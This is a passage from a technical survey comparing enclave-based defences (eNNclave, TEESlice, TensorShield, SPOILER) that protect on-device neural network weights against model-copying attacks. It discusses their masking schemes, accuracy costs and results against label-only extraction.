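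It does report how much computation a more determined attack needs. The run that reached the best range of perplexity with the least computation took 50,000 updates of the first kind and 300,000 of the second. It needed $7.5 \times 10^{18}$ arithmetic operations, about 1.2 times the $6.3 \times 10^{18}$ that the defender had used to lock the model.

By the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, the 51,000-example attack on Llama2-7B took at most $5.3 \times 10^{18}$ operations. Llama2-7B is 11 times the size of the Qwen3 model, so the Qwen3 attack used at least 16 times as much computation per weight. With 500,000 examples and the same five passes, the Llama attack would use up to 61% as much computation per weight as the Qwen3 attack, yet the copy with a hidden first layer still did no better than guessing. Too little computation is therefore not an obvious explanation for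 that failure.

The order of training could matter. Huang and colleagues ran SEM and FT-closed as separate attacks. SEM fits the replacement to the hidden layer's own outputs, while FT-closed trains it on the final output. The Qwen3 attacker used similar steps in sequence, so the second started from weights that were already roughly right. Applying the same sequence to the first layer of Llama2-7B would be a stronger test of SOLID than adding more prompts.

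## Designs that keep private training out of the exposed layers

The schemes in the benchmark of five partitioned classifiers train the network before splitting it, so private training also changes the exposed layers. Zhang and colleagues propose splitting the network before training. The vendor chooses which weights the device owner will be able to read, takes those weights from a public model, freezes them, and trains only the part that goes into the enclave.

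If the exposed layers are identical to a model that anyone can download, a copier who reads them off the device learns at most which public model the vendor chose. A copier facing a wholly shielded version of the same network could download that model too. Any further advantage over this black-box baseline must come from the numbers that pass between the exposed and shielded parts, which the copier may be able to read or change.

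### Private final layers on a public backbone

Schlögl and Böhme (2020) built a simple version of this in *eNNclave*. They took VGG-16, an image network trained on public photographs, and froze its convolution layers (the backbone), which hold 14 million weights. They then trained new final layers, with 5 million weights, to sort photographs of indoor scenes into 67 classes. The enclave runs those final layers and returns only the label.

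Freezing the backbone costs some accuracy, because features learned from public data don't perfectly suit the private task.

| Private task | Public training data | Accuracy, all layers trained | Accuracy, backbone frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | ImageNet photographs | 59.7% | 57.1% |
| Indoor scenes | Photographs of places | 62.9% | 60.1% |
| Ratings of music reviews | Book reviews | 48.5% | 47.0% |

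The test set for music reviews has only 200 texts, so the difference in the last row is three reviews.

Zhang and colleagues measured a much larger average loss of 34% when they applied eNNclave to their own networks and datasets. They put only the last layer in the enclave, so a single linear layer had to adapt the network to the private task. Schlögl and Böhme shielded five layers for images and six for text, and their public data was fairly close to the private task. The 34% loss therefore comes from making the private part very small, and it doesn't rule out the general approach.

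Schlögl and Böhme did not test a copying attack. In their design, as in others that shield only the last layers, a copier can send the enclave made-up features without finding images that produce them.

Altered images probably remain a problem too, because the attacker can calculate gradients through the exposed layers, as with DarkneTZ. Full shielding would not prevent this if the attacker could identify the public backbone some other way.

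### How TEESlice works

TEESlice, the design that Zhang's team developed, spreads the private part through the network instead of putting it all at the end. The vendor builds it as follows:

1. Take a public ResNet18 as the backbone and freeze it.
2. Add small private layers, called slices, each of which carries features from one backbone layer to another nearby. A slice is 18 times smaller than the backbone layer it connects to.
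3. Train the slices on private data, together with one multiplier per slice that controls how much it contributes. The loss penalises both errors and complexity.
4. Remove the slices with the smallest multipliers and retrain. Repeat this as long as accuracy stays within 1% of that of an ordinarily trained victim.
5. On the device, run the slices and the ReLU steps in the enclave, and the backbone's linear layers on the GPU.

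The slices feed their results back into the backbone, so the features that go to the GPU contain private information. A copier who could read them could work out each slice separately. The enclave therefore masks the features before sending them. It rounds each feature $h$ to an 8-bit whole number, adds a random number $r$, and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime $p$:

$$h_e = (h + r) \bmod p.$$

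The GPU applies its linear layer $g$ to $h_e$ and returns the result. Because $g$ is linear, the enclave can remove the mask by subtracting $g(r)$, which it has in advance:

$$g(h) = g(h_e) - g(r) \pmod p.$$

For example, let $g$ multiply by 3, with $p = 257$, $h = 20$ and $r = 250$. The GPU receives 20 + 250 − 257 = 13 and returns 39. The enclave holds 236, the remainder when 3 × 250 is divided by 257. It subtracts 236 from 39 to get −197, then adds 257 to get 60, which is 3 × 20. The value sent to the GPU reveals nothing about $h$, because a random mask makes every value of $h_e$ equally likely. In practice $p$ must be larger than any true output, or the enclave would recover only a remainder.

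A copier who controls the GPU could still add a chosen amount to its output, which would shift the unmasked feature by the same amount. To detect this, the enclave stores a random vector $s$ and the product $Ws$, where $W$ is the layer's weight matrix. It then checks whether the output $y$ returned for input $h$ satisfies $y \cdot s = h \cdot (Ws)$. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the check takes 1,024 multiplications, whereas recomputing the layer takes 262,144. Zhang and colleagues describe the check as periodic, so a copier might be able to alter some features undetected between checks.

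The enclave must never reuse a mask, because subtracting two inputs with the same mask would reveal the difference between them. Computing $g(r)$ takes as much work as running the layer, so an enclave that makes its own masks does the same slow work, just earlier. The vendor can supply masks instead, but the paper's reviewers worried that a heavily used device would run out. The authors replied that the device could request more when its supply falls below about 5%. This requires a network connection, and many on-device products are meant to work without one.

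### Speed and accuracy

On average, the enclave does 4.95% of the arithmetic across the 12 main combinations of network and dataset, compared with 82.13% when designers extend the shielded part backwards from the output. Li and colleagues report 3.44% across 20 combinations.

The saving in time is smaller. On a desktop computer, the TEESlice replacements for ResNet18 handled 46.63 to 65.24 images a second, compared with 7.67 when the whole model was shielded and 288.56 on an unprotected GPU. Moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 35.61% of TEESlice's running time, while running the backbone on the GPU took 2.84%.

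Zhang's team put TEESlice's relative accuracy loss at 0.34%. This excludes AlexNet, for which TEESlice mostly improved accuracy because its ResNet18 backbone is a more capable network. The team's published figures for the ResNet18 and VGG16 victims give a slightly larger loss of 0.5%. The ResNet18 victims allow the most direct comparison because they have the same design as the backbone. Their average loss is 1.5%, and on CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 79.94% to 76.79%, well outside the pruning step's 1% tolerance. These losses are still far smaller than eNNclave's 34%.

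### Copying TEESlice from labels

Zhang and colleagues ran the same label-only attack on TEESlice as on the older schemes. Copies of models protected by TEESlice averaged 29.1% accuracy, 1.23 times the black-box baseline, compared with 78.3% for copies of models protected by DarkneTZ. Fidelity showed the same pattern. The table averages five networks on each dataset.

| Dataset | Fidelity, last layer shielded | Fidelity, TEESlice | Fidelity, everything shielded |
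|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.5% | 26.7% | 16.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.8% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| STL10 | 94.1% | 31.4% | 19.5% |
| UTKFace | 94.9% | 49.5% | 46.3% |

TEESlice also defended against altered images better than DarkneTZ, which shields the last layers. Images made with a copy of the victim model fooled the victim 12.0% of the time on average under TEESlice, compared with 99.7% under DarkneTZ.

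Private weights are unlikely to explain why the copies beat the baseline by 23%, since they are all inside the enclave. In the baseline, the victim is a different, ordinarily trained network, and the copy has a different architecture. TEESlice copies also do worse than the baseline on CIFAR-100 but better on STL10. A cleaner control would shield the whole of the same TEESlice network.

The sweep of query budgets up to 30,000 provides better evidence. It showed no significant difference between TEESlice and full shielding (p = 0.81). The test could have missed a real difference, but when the copier used a plain ResNet18 against both kinds of victim, the copies did only 0.76% better against TEESlice.

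The attacker in these tests partly adapts to the defence, and by default knows the public backbone and where the slices are. Zhang's team also tried copies built from the backbone alone and copies with the original victim's architecture. An attacker who could pick the best of the three each time would average 32.7% accuracy, or 1.47 times the baseline. Those copies would still be poor, and the ratio overstates the attacker's advantage because the baseline attacker had only one architecture to try. In none of the tests did the attacker try to tamper with the masked exchange.

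Kang, Choe and colleagues (2026), who propose a rival design in *SPOILER*, repeated the label-only test with three networks and three datasets. Their copies of TEESlice victims reached 1.01 times the baseline. This strongly supports TEESlice because the result comes from competitors whose baseline copies were much more accurate than those of Zhang's team.

### Private slices for language models

Li and colleagues extend TEESlice to language models using LoRA, a common method that leaves a model's large weight matrices unchanged and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each one. These thin matrices become the private slices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a pair with an inner width of 8 has 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in the original matrix.

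Masking works badly for attention, however, because attention multiplies two sets of features that both depend on the input. With masks $r_q$ and $r_k$ added to features $x_q$ and $x_k$, the GPU's product expands to

$$(x_q + r_q)(x_k + r_k) = x_q x_k + x_q r_k + r_q x_k + r_q r_k.$$

The enclave can prepare only the last term in advance. Computing the two middle terms takes more computation than computing $x_q x_k$ directly, so sending the work to the GPU saves no computation. Li and colleagues replace some attention modules with a version that multiplies features only by fixed weights. This version performs worse than ordinary attention, so the choice of which modules to replace is learned during training.

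Keeping private training out of the exposed layers protects only what the vendor adds to a public model. If the base model itself is secret, as in the experiments on hiding decoder layers, the vendor has no public backbone to expose.

### Choosing what to shield after training

*TensorShield* (2025) keeps the older order, training first and splitting afterwards, so it works on models that vendors have already trained. It tries to find the few weight arrays, or tensors, that a copier most needs. Each tensor $k$ with $n$ weights gets a score:

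$$I_k = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\,\Delta w_i\right) \times \left(1 - \cos(f_{\text{victim}}, f_{\text{public}})\right).$$

The first factor estimates how much the tensor's latest training updates changed the loss $L$, averaged over its weights. The second compares heat maps of which parts of an image matter at that layer in the victim and in the public model. If the maps are alike, the score is close to zero, since the copier could get much the same tensor from the public model.

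The vendor then simulates a label-only attack with different numbers of top-scoring tensors shielded, looking for the smallest shielded set that keeps the copy within about one percentage point of the accuracy it would reach with everything shielded. To save time, the vendor measures how quickly the copy's loss falls in the first 20 or so training passes instead of completing all 100.

In the final tests, which used the same label-only output and query limit as those by Zhang's team, copies were on average 1.03 times as accurate as copies of fully shielded models. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, this level of protection required shielding only about 8% of the weights. Shielding the last four layers, which hold over 85% of the weights, failed to protect the same model. The position of the shielded weights matters more than their number, at least against this attack.

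That qualification matters because the paper tested the defence with essentially the same attack it had used to choose the tensors. The paper assumes an attacker who knows the defence but doesn't test one who changes method in response. It also reports task accuracy, not fidelity.

An adaptive attacker might not need labels to recover the weights that TensorShield shields. For the CIFAR-100 model, TensorShield ran the critical tensors in the enclave without masking the features around them, so the device owner can apparently read what enters and leaves each shielded stretch of the network. Li and colleagues identified the same weakness in Serdab. Suppose a shielded convolution has filters of 3 × 3 positions over 256 channels, or 2,304 weights per filter. If its output covers 8 × 8 positions, each image gives 64 linear equations per filter, so about 36 varied images would be enough to solve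 for the weights. A ReLU before the exit would hide some of the equations, so the attacker would need more images.

### Training the exposed part to mislead

SPOILER, the design by Kang and colleagues, does train the exposed part on private data, but partly to make it wrong. An automatic search first finds a small network that fits in the enclave and runs quickly there. The exposed backbone sends it compressed features, and nothing returns to the GPU, so the two can run at the same time. The vendor then trains both parts to minimise

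$$\beta\,H(y, M_c) + (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{KD}}(M_c, M_t) - \lambda\,H(y, M_b).$$

Here $H$ is the cross-entropy loss from earlier and $y$ is the true label. The first two terms train the combined network $M_c$ to predict the true label and to match a teacher network $M_t$. The third term is subtracted, so training rewards the backbone $M_b$ for giving wrong answers on its own. This reward has no upper limit, so Kang and colleagues cap the size of each training step and keep $\lambda$ between 0.001 and 0.01.

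Their attacker receives only labels, again with a budget of 1% of the training data. The table gives task accuracy because the paper does not report fidelity. Here, DarkneTZ shields the last three layers or blocks, not just the last one. ViT-Base is a large image network built from transformer layers.

| Network and dataset | Unprotected victim | Copy, DarkneTZ | Copy, TEESlice | Copy, everything shielded | Copy, SPOILER |
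|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.44% | 89.93% | 57.92% | 57.56% | 12.36% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 79.55% | 40.70% | 21.01% | 21.33% | 2.20% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-10 | 98.63% | 97.56% | 93.98% | 93.27% | 10.00% |
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 92.55% | 76.60% | 32.11% | 32.03% | 1.41% |

Kang and colleagues give SPOILER's average as 0.08 times the baseline, though their nine published results average about 0.11. Both figures make SPOILER look more secure than full shielding, which can't be right. The attacker in their tests always started from the poisoned weights. An attacker who noticed that the copy did little better than chance could discard those weights, download the public model and get the baseline result, which is 57.56% instead of 12.36% for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. SPOILER's protection is therefore no better than 1.00 times the baseline.

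Copies could be more accurate than these results suggest. The enclave receives only the backbone's features for each image, yet the combined ResNet18 is 95.84% accurate on CIFAR-10, so at least some exposed layers must still carry the information that separates the classes. A copier could freeze those layers and train new ones on top. Kang and colleagues did not test this, or a copier who starts again from the public model. The ViT-Base copy's score of exactly 10.00% is what it would get by giving every image the same label, so that training run may have collapsed.

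### How much the labels still teach

TEESlice comes closest to removing the advantage that exposed weights give a copier, and its competitors' tests support this. But even matching the black-box baseline, where every layer is shielded, can give weak protection, as the table above shows. In that baseline, a ViT-Base copy trained on about 500 labels reached 93.27% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 98.63%. The copier needed no private weights because the public model already had good features for the task.

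The new results also change how the older schemes compare with the baseline. Under the same limit on labels, the baseline copy of ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 was 57.56% accurate in the new tests and 19.88% accurate in the tests by Zhang's team. This supports the suspicion that training settings lowered the earlier baseline's accuracy. Copies of DarkneTZ victims are 1.6 times as accurate as the stronger baseline, compared with 4.4 times as accurate as the earlier one, even though DarkneTZ shielded more layers.

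A vendor who freezes a public backbone loses less accuracy if the backbone suits the private task. But a well-suited backbone also helps the copier, who can download it and then needs fewer labels to reproduce the model. The designs work best where public features are useful but a few labels per class are not enough to train a good copy, as with ViT-Base on CIFAR-100, where the copy of the fully shielded victim reached only 32.03%.

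A protected model that runs faster can also be copied faster. At TEESlice's 46.63 images a second on CIFAR-100, a copier could collect 30,000 labels in under 11 minutes, compared with just over an hour for a ResNet18 wholly inside the enclave. Zhang and colleagues accept that black-box attacks still work against TEESlice and leave them to other defences. The enclave could count its answers and stop at a limit, which Schlögl and Böhme note is possible with known techniques. That limit would have to be below 500 to prevent the ViT-Base copy.
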